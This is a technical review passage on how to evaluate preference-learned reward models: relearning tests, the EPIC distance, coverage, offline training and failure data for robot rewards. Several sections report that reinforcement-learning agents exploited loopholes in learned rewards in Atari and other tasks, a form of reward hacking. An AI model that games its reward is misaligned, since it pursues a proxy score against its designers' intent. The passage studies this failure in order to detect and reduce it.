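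McKinney and colleagues test a learned reward by freezing it and training new agents, called relearners, on it. In HalfCheetah, they repeated reward learning ten times for each setting and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, for 50 relearning runs per setting. The relearners used the same algorithm as the sampler, the agent that generated trajectories during reward learning. In their gridworlds, they computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training one by trial and error, so weak optimisation could not explain a poor result.

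A relearner can also succeed with a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, the user's favourite. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. The test covers only the environment in which the relearner trains, and each test requires a full training run.

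### Frozen rewards in Atari

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran an early relearning experiment on nine Atari games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. In the original runs, they trained the reward model and the agent together for 50 million steps with 6,800 labels. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

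A new agent trained on a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the ordinary loop, even though learning should have been easier without the poor reward estimates of early training. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, the predicted reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. The frozen models came from the best runs, so bad luck in reward learning is unlikely to explain these failures.

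When labelling continues during training, a labeller can mark behaviour that exploits the learned reward as bad once it appears often enough in the clips. In this setting, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score while the predicted reward rose, but exploitation persisted only when the reward was frozen. They took this as an argument for keeping a person in the loop. It also means that the sampler's score partly measures how well the labels kept up with the agent.

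They also plotted the learned reward against the true reward, each summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Perfect agreement would put all the points on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the points for most games were reasonably close to one, and the learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge looked sound. But the plots used only play from the successful agent, so they could not show how the reward model would score the exploits that a new agent found.

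### Measuring distance with EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions without training an agent. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores changes that never affect the best policy: potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number and, in discounted tasks that never end, adding a constant to the reward at every step.

The first step removes the shaping. For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, the canonical reward is

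C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, A is a random action, and E denotes the average. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term and Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the average, where the potentials of the random states cancel. These two additions sum to zero, so the total doesn't change.

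For example, take two equally likely states x and y, a single action and γ = 0.9. The original reward pays 1 for moving from x to y and nothing otherwise. The shaped version uses Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| y to y | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

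The second step draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which the experimenter chooses, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. Pearson correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so the distance does too. EPIC is therefore a pseudometric, meaning that two reward functions with different values can be at distance zero, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

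EPIC can detect errors that training a new agent on the learned reward would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two gridworld rewards that have the same best route when every move succeeds. On a slippery grid, one of them makes it worth taking a detour to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, although agents trained with them on the non-slippery grid would behave identically.

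They also proved that a small distance limits the damage. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, its loss in true return is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that neither reward's best policy ever makes a transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. The bound holds in any environment that meets this condition, but it is loose. If all rewards are about the same size, it exceeds the largest possible loss once D passes 1/8, even with K = 1.

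A large distance between the learned and true rewards doesn't imply a bad policy. In a 10-by-10 gridworld, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance to the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps of sampler training, while relearners kept performing well. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards could avoid this in every environment. For example, if actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy does equally well under any reward that depends only on the state.

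### Why the coverage distribution matters

To break their own method, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for the maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, on the opposite side of the wall from the agent, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two:

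| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of agents trained on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With expert transitions, the estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was the same as between the true reward and itself. Random transitions also made Mirage seem closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences, even though the learned reward trained good agents. Only a mixture of expert and random actions showed that Mirage was a bad reward, because the expert's actions took the agent round the wall and the random ones made it stray towards the mirage.

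Mirage is an artificial case, and the learned rewards ranked the same under all three distributions. But Tien and colleagues found similar reversals with ordinary learned rewards. On the preference data, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but on the trained policies' behaviour it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). Noisy labels also produced a reversal of this kind. An EPIC distance computed on the preference data can therefore miss much the same errors as held-out accuracy. Computing it on the relearner's behaviour as well reveals those errors, but requires training an agent, which EPIC otherwise avoids.

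EPIC's first step also has a coverage problem. It samples S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a jump across the maze. A neural network reward model has not been trained on such transitions, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for relying on the inaccurate values the model gives them.

*STARC* (2023) raises a different objection. It calls a metric sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and it proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound. In the frozen pond example from the previous section, a reward of −25 for the far bank and 225 for the water averages zero in training. Adding 1 to both values makes crossing worth 1 on average, and subtracting 1 makes it worth −1. If staying put earns nothing, the best policy is to cross under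 the first reward and stay put under the second, yet the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it grows with the size of the rewards, but it is too weak to be useful.

### Estimating the distribution shift

Accuracy and distance both depend on the behaviour examined, so it helps to know how far a trained policy has moved from the preference data. Tien and colleagues estimated this by training a network, called a discriminator, to predict whether a state-action pair came from the reward model's training data or from the trained policy. They used pairs from 50 trajectories of each.

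Let p be the distribution of pairs in the preference data and q the distribution under the policy. With equal amounts of data from each, an ideal discriminator assigns a pair the probability q/(p + q) of coming from the policy, so the log-odds are ln(q/p). If that probability is 90%, the pair is nine times as common under the policy as in the preference data, and the log-odds are about 2.2.

Averaging the log-odds over the policy's pairs estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Averaging the log-odds over the preference data and reversing the sign estimates the divergence from p to q. Tien and colleagues report the sum of the two estimates. In Feeding, for example, the sum rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when they hid information about the food from the reward model.

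The estimate of the shift is best read as a warning sign, because its size depends mainly on how confident the discriminator becomes when the two sources barely overlap. A shift is also not bad in itself, since a policy that improves on everything in the dataset must produce trajectories unlike those in it. But improvement is a weak explanation for the shift in these experiments, because the preference data included the expert's own trajectories.

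Tien and colleagues tried subtracting the estimate from the reward during training, using four penalty weights from 0.01 to 10, but performance did not improve. They kept the discriminator fixed throughout and suggest that it gave the agent another learned function to exploit.

### How offline training can hide a bad reward

In the experiments above, agents could try out new behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded transitions. The reward model assigns a reward to each transition, and the algorithm never acts in the environment. This is safe and requires no new data, but the learned reward may have contributed very little to a good result.

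Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many on deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, the wrong rewards produced good policies, a few of which beat policies trained on the true reward.

Their explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions that could lead outside the recorded data. The policy therefore learns to stay within that data. Recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, stop when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time also stays upright. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate which behaviour is good, and policies trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded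 behaviour. Recordings of an expert can hide almost any error in the reward, because a policy can perform well by copying them.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used a simple control. Before testing learned rewards, they trained policies with every reward set to zero, and again with every reward set to the dataset's average. Three of their 17 datasets show the range of results:

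| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

Degradation is the gap between the true-reward score and the best of the other three scores, divided by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst of them. In Hopper, a learned reward that led to a score of 1,150 would not be evidence that learning succeeded, since a constant does as well. The constant probably beat zero there because it was positive, so the robot received reward for every step before it fell. In the maze, the recordings contain trips to many places, so the policy needs the reward to learn where to go. Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20%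 degradation and kept five datasets for their main tests.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, applied the same control to 12 tasks. They used five methods to learn a reward from 60 comparisons, and plotted the score of each learned reward's policy beside the scores for the true reward and zero reward. On most tasks, those two scores marked the top and bottom of the range. The methods differed clearly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but their policies all performed about as well as the true-reward policies or slightly worse.

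Zhou and Biyik treat this as another case of the weak relationship between how well a reward model predicts preferences and how good the policies trained on it are. Offline training may also have contributed, since an algorithm that keeps every policy close to the same recordings reduces the effect of differences between rewards. Training new agents online on the same five sets of reward models would separate the two explanations.

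## How the agent that supplies the trajectories shapes the reward

In the usual training loop, the labeller sees only what the sampler does. A sampler that trains for longer behaves better, so the labeller sees more good behaviour and less bad. McKinney and colleagues found that in HalfCheetah, as the samplers improved, new agents trained on the final learned rewards performed worse.

### Longer sampler training in HalfCheetah

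They varied the sampler's training budget, the total number of steps it takes in the environment during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million. They kept the feedback at 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread across 50 rounds, and used ten reward-learning runs per budget and five relearners for each.

Samplers and relearners both used soft actor-critic with the same settings. The reward model had two hidden layers of 256 units and took the state, action and next state as inputs. The true reward is close to a linear function of these inputs, so it should have been easy to learn.

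Samplers with larger budgets earned higher true returns, but their relearners earned lower ones. An experimenter who looked only at the sampler would have chosen the largest budget, which gave the worst reward for training a new agent. The paper plots the average returns with 90% confidence bands but does not list the exact values.

To find the cause, McKinney and colleagues plotted the true reward of the labelled segments from one run with the smallest budget (1 million steps) and one with the largest (8 million). The segments from the smaller run covered the range from low to high reward fairly well, while those from the larger run were concentrated at the high end.

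The timing of the rounds helps explain this. The sampler trains for 20,000 steps between rounds at the smallest budget and 160,000 at the largest. During its first 200,000 steps, when the robot is likely to be clumsy, the labeller compares about 400 pairs at the smallest budget and 80 at the largest. Nearly all the remaining comparisons at the largest budget show a well-practised agent.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model then overfits to high-reward behaviour and gives poor guidance to an untrained agent. Suppose the robot earns about 0 per step when it flails, 2 when it shuffles forward and 6 when it runs. Comparing runs worth 5.9 and 6.1 per step trains the model to distinguish a fast run from a slightly faster one, but does little to determine how it scores flailing and shuffling, which are all a new agent can do. If the model scores flailing higher than shuffling,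 the new agent has no incentive to start moving forward.

### Testing the explanation

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one example dataset from each end of the range. McKinney and colleagues varied the budget rather than the dataset itself, so other things changed along with the dataset.

With a larger budget, the sampler has up to eight times as long to exploit each version of the reward before new labels correct it. More of the labels may then correct exploits specific to that sampler, which a new agent might not repeat.

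A dataset of similar, skilled segments also has noisier labels, because more of its pairs have close totals, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the labeller makes more errors on close pairs. If two 50-step segments differ by 0.1 reward per step, their totals differ by 5, and the labeller picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If they differ by 0.02 per step, the labeller picks the better one only 73% of the time. It isn't obvious whether having more close pairs helps or hurts, because their labels also give information about the size of the gaps.

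True returns alone don't show how the relearners failed, either. A relearner may have got stuck because the reward gave it no useful direction early on, as the explanation predicts, or it may have found bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Scoring the sampler and the relearner under the frozen reward, as Tien and colleagues did with their policies, would help separate these cases.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the dataset by saving all the trajectories from one 8-million-step run and drawing several sets of 2,000 comparisons from them. One set would keep the sampler's natural mix, another would contain equal numbers of segments from each band of true reward, and a third only high-reward segments. The experimenter would then fit a new reward model to each set in the same way and train relearners on each model. If the evenly spread set produced much better relearners,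 the composition of the data would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with a labeller who always picks the better segment would remove differences in label noise between the sets.

The existing runs would also allow an easier check. Each budget has ten learned rewards, so one could compare datasets within the same budget to see whether those with more low-reward segments led to better relearners.

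### A gridworld without the failure

McKinney and colleagues also varied how long the sampler trained in a 10-by-10 gridworld, where the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns 10 for reaching the lower right cell. The reward model received only the agent's current cell as input. At first, more training improved both the sampler and the relearner, and the relearners did slightly better than their samplers. Performance then levelled off, and further training didn't significantly harm the relearners, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps.

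McKinney and colleagues suggest that learning in such a small world tends to either succeed or fail completely. If the sampler finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, the relearner can only match it. If the sampler explores too little, reward learning fails altogether. Neither case would produce the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah.

The way the relearners were obtained may matter more. In the gridworld, the relearner was a near-optimal policy computed directly from the frozen reward, so it never had to improve step by step from random behaviour. A reward that is correct at the goal but uninformative along the way is enough for this kind of planning, but it could leave a HalfCheetah agent stuck. If the HalfCheetah failures occurred because the reward gave untrained agents too little guidance, this gridworld experiment couldn't have reproduced them.

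The standard settings for the gridworld experiments also took 10% of the comparisons from initial random trajectories, which guaranteed some data on bad behaviour. The gridworld result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. The growing EPIC distance shows that the learned reward became less accurate somewhere, but the errors didn't change the best route. Planning doesn't protect against every error. In a larger gridworld, which McKinney and colleagues used to study ensembles, some computed policies led to places the sampler had rarely visited, where the learned reward was falsely high.

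### HalfCheetah with recordings from expert to random

Tien and colleagues trained HalfCheetah reward models on a fixed set of recordings instead of a sampler's output. As in their other tasks, they added random actions to an expert policy, so the recordings covered the whole range from skilled running to flailing. The good policy in this table trained on the true reward, and its true return was 3,446.6:

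| Trajectories | Comparisons | Validation accuracy | Learned return: new policy | Learned return: good policy | True return: new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 780 | 97.1% | 1,608.5 | 1,101.1 | 1,626.5 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 99.3% | 684.1 | 676.2 | 2,968.3 |
| 324 | 52,326 | 99.7% | 190.6 | 816.0 | 1,236.7 |

With 40 trajectories, the learned reward wrongly gave the new policy a higher return than the good one, although the new policy's true return was less than half the good policy's. With 120, the two learned returns were almost equal, and the new policy reached 86% of the good policy's true return. With 324, as the previous section described, the learned reward favoured the good policy, but training fell short. Judging the rewards by true return alone would therefore be misleading, because the one learned from the largest dataset would look the worst.

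These results fit McKinney and colleagues' explanation, because data ranging from good to bad behaviour could produce a usable HalfCheetah reward. They also show that such a range isn't enough on its own, since the set of 40 trajectories covered the same noise levels as the set of 324.

The amount of behaviour labelled probably does not explain the difference between the two studies. If each of Tien and colleagues' trajectories lasted the default 1,000 steps, their three datasets contained 40,000, 120,000 and 324,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues' 2,000 pairs contained at most 200,000 steps. But the studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, used error-free labels, gave the reward model different inputs and collected all the data in advance.

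Tien and colleagues attribute their success in HalfCheetah to its simple true reward, which depends mainly on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs. Their other tasks had the same spread of noise levels, but the learned rewards led to bad behaviour at every dataset size.

### Four ways to build a pool of trajectories

An experimenter who doesn't want to rely on a sampler's output can collect trajectories in other ways, each of which tends to leave something out:

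| Source | What it shows | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert with random actions | Gradual decline from skill to flailing | Consistent but mistaken strategies |
| Checkpoints saved during training | The stages one agent went through | Strategies that this agent never tried |
| Untrained policy | Flailing | Skilled behaviour |
| Staged failures | Errors chosen by the designer | Errors nobody thought of |

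Adding noise to an expert's actions is convenient because average performance falls steadily as the noise increases. But the result is mostly a shaky version of the expert, whereas a learning agent can repeat the same mistake smoothly, like the fast spinning in Reacher. With added noise, the worse trajectories are also jerkier, so a reward model could learn to penalise jerky movement instead of failure at the task.

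Checkpoints are saved copies of an agent from different points in its training. Their behavior should be closer than noise-based behavior to what a relearner will do, because a relearner also starts out performing badly and improves. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that noise worked as well as checkpoints, or better. This is weak evidence for noise in general, because it comes from one task. In their main Reacher experiments, the noise-based data also led to success rates of no more than 10%, so the checkpoints may only have matched a poor result.

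The spread of returns in data recorded during an agent's training also depends on how one samples the data. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) plots the returns of several kinds of robot data. Expert recordings cluster at high returns, while data accumulated during an expert's training ranges from early failures to later competence. In HalfCheetah, the labelled segments came evenly from the sampler's whole training run, but in the 8-million-step example most of them showed high-reward behaviour. Choosing checkpoints evenly by performance instead of by time would avoid this imbalance.

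Early trajectories are an easy source of bad behaviour, and an agent can make them more varied by exploring before any labelling starts. PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, includes this exploration phase. McKinney and colleagues used a similar method without it.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) tested PEBBLE's rewards by freezing them and using them to train new agents on two simulated walking tasks. The new agents did worse than, as well as, or better than the original agents, depending on the amount of feedback. Relearning therefore does not always fail. PEBBLE's initial exploration may have helped, but the tasks and labels also differed from those in McKinney and colleagues' experiment.

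Combining good trajectories from one source with bad ones from another can produce a reward that discourages exploration. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a gridworld experiment that compared trajectories from a reference policy with trajectories from a policy trained on the current reward. The reference policy visited only three of the cells that contained tomatoes, but its trajectories were usually preferred. The reward model trained with the standard preference loss therefore assigned high reward to whatever the reference policy did, and the new policy copied that behaviour without exploring actions that might have been better. To fix this, the paper adds terms to the loss that favour lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising the reward of the preferred behaviour.

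### Adding failures to a dataset of successes

Robotics data contains especially little bad behaviour, because people mostly record and share successful demonstrations. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading robot reward models gave too much reward to unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. They attribute this to the lack of failures in the training data, and report that even a modest amount of real bad behaviour brought the models closer to human preferences.

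Liang and colleagues measured the effect of adding failures when they developed Robometer. In a simulated experiment, they started with 1,709 successful demonstrations and added 1,929 failures, which they made by replaying demonstrations with random noise in every action. They also trained versions on their full dataset, with and without its failures, and tested those on new recordings from several laboratories. Rank correlation is 1 when the model orders failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly, and −1 when it reverses them:

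| Training | Simulation: rank correlation | Simulation: success minus failure | New recordings: rank correlation | New recordings: success minus failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels, successes only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failures added | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

"Success minus failure" is the average difference in final reward. New agents also learned two simulated tasks faster with the reward model trained on failures.

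The simulated gain probably overstates the benefit. Liang and colleagues made the test failures in the same way as the training failures, and adding failures more than doubled the dataset, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. The smaller gain on new recordings is a better guide. The supervision differs from ordinary preference learning. The comparisons train one output to predict which of two videos is better, while the reward comes from a separate output trained on progress labels. The comparisons affect the reward only through the network that the two outputs share.

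Other projects construct failures more deliberately. *RoboReward* (2026) cuts successful recordings short or pairs them with the wrong instruction. This takes little effort, but the videos contain no dropped objects or collisions. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore caused failures in a simulator. They moved the target of a grasp so that the gripper closed on air, turned off collision avoidance, or rotated the arm during transport until the object fell. They trained their reward model on a progress score for every moment, not on comparisons. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.081 with failures in the training data and 0.131 without them.

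Training on synthetic failures may not prepare a model for another robot policy's mistakes. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 attempts by a single pretrained policy, 69% of which failed. On their test set, Fang and colleagues' model had an error of 0.336, while models trained on Zhao and colleagues' data had errors below 0.1. Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar tasks and a different definition of progress.

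### Which failures, and how many

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the successful robot demonstrations fixed for five real tasks, such as stacking cups, and varied the source of the failures:

- An operator guided the robot arm through a mistake by hand, and the robot then replayed it.
- A pretrained policy called π₀ attempted the task.
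- A person made mistakes with their own hands on video.
- A simulator replayed a successful demonstration with an error inserted.

They fine-tuned Robometer on each set. People or the simulator gave every trajectory a partial-credit score between 0 and 1, so the supervision combined scores with comparisons. The test set contained 250 attempts by two other policies.

Adding five trajectories per task improved the reward model whichever source they came from. The hand-guided failures helped most, and human videos ranked second, ahead of π₀'s own attempts. That order might change if the reward model were tested on π₀'s mistakes, which are the ones that matter when π₀ is the policy being trained.

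Adding more failures did not always help. Ten attempts per task by π₀ were as useful as five hand-guided trajectories, but 20 made the reward model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Simulated failures helped the model at up to ten per task and harmed it at 25 to 30. With five simulated trajectories per task, plain, untextured scenes worked as well as realistic ones, but with ten, the untextured scenes made the model worse than the original. Training time grew with the dataset, however, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra data or the extra training caused the decline. The HalfCheetah experiment has much the same problem.

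They then used the reward models to improve π₀ on three tasks with a real robot, with 20 trials per task. The average success rate was 40% after training with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned versions, highest with hand-guided failures. The best and worst sources differ by only eight trials out of 60, too few to rank the sources with confidence. The benefit over the original model is clearer, especially in cup stacking, where training with the original reduced success from 45% to 5%. A person also labeled each attempt as a success or failure, so the learned reward wasn't the only feedback.

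None of these experiments changed the share of failures while keeping the total number of trajectories the same. Zhao and colleagues kept the ratio at about seven failures to three successes and varied the number of tasks, spreading 4,739 trajectories over 10, 25 or 50 of them. They trained the model on labels for progress and final success, not on comparisons. With 50 tasks instead of ten, the average error over all 50 tasks fell from 0.176 to 0.126, but the error on the original ten rose from 0.120 to 0.139. With 23,608 trajectories over the 50 tasks, the error on the original ten fell to 0.109.

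## Why coverage governs generalisation

Varied trajectories help a reward model when the comparisons constrain its output for behaviour it will later score. Pukdee and colleagues made this idea precise by working out what the usual loss fits when the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, and then bounding the learned reward's error on behaviour from a different source.

### What the loss fits

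Let ω be the true probability that the labeller prefers one behaviour to another, p the probability that the reward model predicts, and w the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. Apart from a constant, the expected cross-entropy loss is

sum over all pairs of w × KL(ω ‖ p)

where the KL divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right. If the labeller's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, every term can reach zero. If they don't, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them, which is called a projection. The weights w determine what counts as closest, so the learned reward depends on which pairs the labeller sees.

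Suppose that a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three behaviours the same reward. If the labeller's preferences stay the same but 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs, the best fit puts A above B by 0.68, with C halfway between. The model then predicts that the labeller will choose A over C 58% of the time, but the labeller actually does so 30% of the time.

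Pukdee and colleagues tested this by adding cycles to synthetic preferences. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward approached the projection and its error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the labels followed the formula.

The theory also describes what happens when a designer draws winners from a pool of good behaviour and losers, independently, from a pool of bad behaviour. The loss then recovers the reward

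r = ln(frequency among winners / frequency among losers)

A behaviour that makes up 9% of the good pool and 3% of the bad pool gets a reward of ln(9/3), or about 1.1, regardless of how good it actually is. For a behaviour in neither pool, the ratio is undefined. If the designer instead makes each loser by editing its winner, for example by replaying a demonstration in simulation with an error inserted, the winner and loser are no longer independent and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

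### Margin and connectivity

The margin of a pair is the difference between the two true rewards. How accurately a model ranks pairs depends on how large the margins are and how well the model estimates them. An error of 1.5 in the estimate cannot reverse the order of a pair whose margin is 2, but it can if the margin is 1.

Connectivity describes how well the comparisons constrain those estimates. Let P be the distribution of compared pairs and Q the distribution of behaviour on which the model will be tested. For a reward function f, let Δf be the difference between its values for the two behaviours in a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value of

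λ = E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_Q(f − g)

over all pairs of reward functions f and g that the model could represent. The numerator is their disagreement about the pairs that the labeller compares. The denominator is their disagreement about test behaviour, ignoring any constant difference between them. If two candidate rewards agree on every compared pair but differ at test time, λ is zero and the data cannot show which is right.

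Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the estimated margins of test pairs is at most a fixed multiple of

(1/λ) × (1/c) × [complexity + M√(ln(2/δ)/n)]

Here n is the number of comparisons. The complexity term measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise, so it is larger for more flexible classes. For many classes, it also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With these classes, a dataset with a quarter of the connectivity needs 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

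The constants c and M depend on B, the largest absolute reward the model can give. The first is c = σ(2B)[1 − σ(2B)], where σ is the logistic function. It is 0.105 for B = 1 but only 0.000045 for B = 5, because near-certain answers provide little information about the size of the reward gap.

A second bound covers accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least

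(share of test pairs with margin ≥ k) − D × (error terms) / (k²λ)

where D is a constant and the error terms are those of the first bound without 1/λ. Lowering k counts more pairs as safely separated, but halving it quadruples the amount subtracted. Good connectivity can make up for small margins only to a limited extent.

### Four behaviours

Suppose that a reward model is just a table with one number for each of four behaviours. A and B are two ways of flailing, C and D are two ways of running, and all four are equally likely at test time. Connectivity then has a simple form. Draw a graph with a node for each behaviour and a link for each compared pair, weighted by its share of the comparisons. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix with each node's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the link weights elsewhere. Connectivity is the number of behaviours times the second-smallest eigenvalue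 of this matrix. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison.)

If the labeller compares only A with B and C with D, the Laplacian, with a weight of 1 on each link, is

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The second zero reflects a real gap in the data. Subtracting 10 from the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the predictions for either compared pair, so a model that fits the data perfectly may still rate running below flailing. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not correct this.

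Adding B against C turns the graph into a chain and raises the second-smallest eigenvalue to 0.59. Comparing all six pairs raises it to 4. But with a weight of 1 on each link, all six pairs represent twice as many comparisons as the chain's three. Dividing by the number of pairs corrects for this:

| Pairs compared | Eigenvalue, weight 1 per pair | Eigenvalue, equal total | Connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
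| A–B, C–D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| All six | 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

The chain is weaker because its estimate of the gap between A and D adds up three estimates, each with its own error. With 600 comparisons between behaviours of nearly equal reward, the standard error of that gap is about 0.24 for the chain and 0.14 for all six pairs. For the gap between A and B it is 0.14 in both designs, so spreading the comparisons over all six pairs does not make that estimate less precise. Averaged over all six gaps, the chain's squared error is 1.7 times as large. This is smaller than the 3.4-fold difference in connectivity, which measures the worst case.

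Each link also needs enough comparisons. If only six of the 600 comparisons are between B and C, and the rest are split between the other two links of the chain, connectivity is 0.04 and the standard error of the gap between flailing and running is about 0.8.

Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same weights to score every behaviour. Suppose, for example, that the reward model is a single number times the robot's speed, and that A, B, C and D have speeds 0, 1, 5 and 6. Comparing only A with B and C with D then gives a connectivity of 0.15 instead of 0, because either comparison helps to determine the one unknown number. The chain gives 0.92, and all six pairs still give 2.67. The assumption that reward is proportional to speed takes the place of the missing comparisons, so the learned reward for running is right only if that assumption is correct.

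Theorists use "feature-level coverage" to mean that the data vary the features the reward depends on, even if they don't include every behaviour. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) relies on a condition of this kind in its analysis of language models.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 items, each a random vector, using a small neural network as the true reward and training another of the same design to recover it. They made each item appear as the loser with frequency proportional to exp(αr), where r is its true reward, and varied α. When α is negative, low-reward items appear more often as losers, which the paper calls easy negatives. When α is positive, high-reward items do, and the paper calls these hard negatives. They measured accuracy over all pairs of items, with each pair equally likely.

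| α | Typical loser | Estimated connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −16 | Among the worst | 0.033 |
| −4 | Bad | 0.957 |
| −0.5 | Slightly below average | 3.967 |
| 0 | Any item, equally often | 3.280 |
| 4 | Good | 0.489 |
| 16 | Among the best | 0.006 |

The name "easy" is slightly misleading at the extremes, because the experiment has to draw winners in proportion to exp((α + 1)r) to keep the true reward the same. At α = −16, the winners are nearly as bad as the losers. At α = 16, both come from the top of the range, much as most comparisons in the longest HalfCheetah runs were between skilled segments. Connectivity peaks near α = −0.5, where the sampling favours good items for winners exactly as much as it favours bad items for losers.

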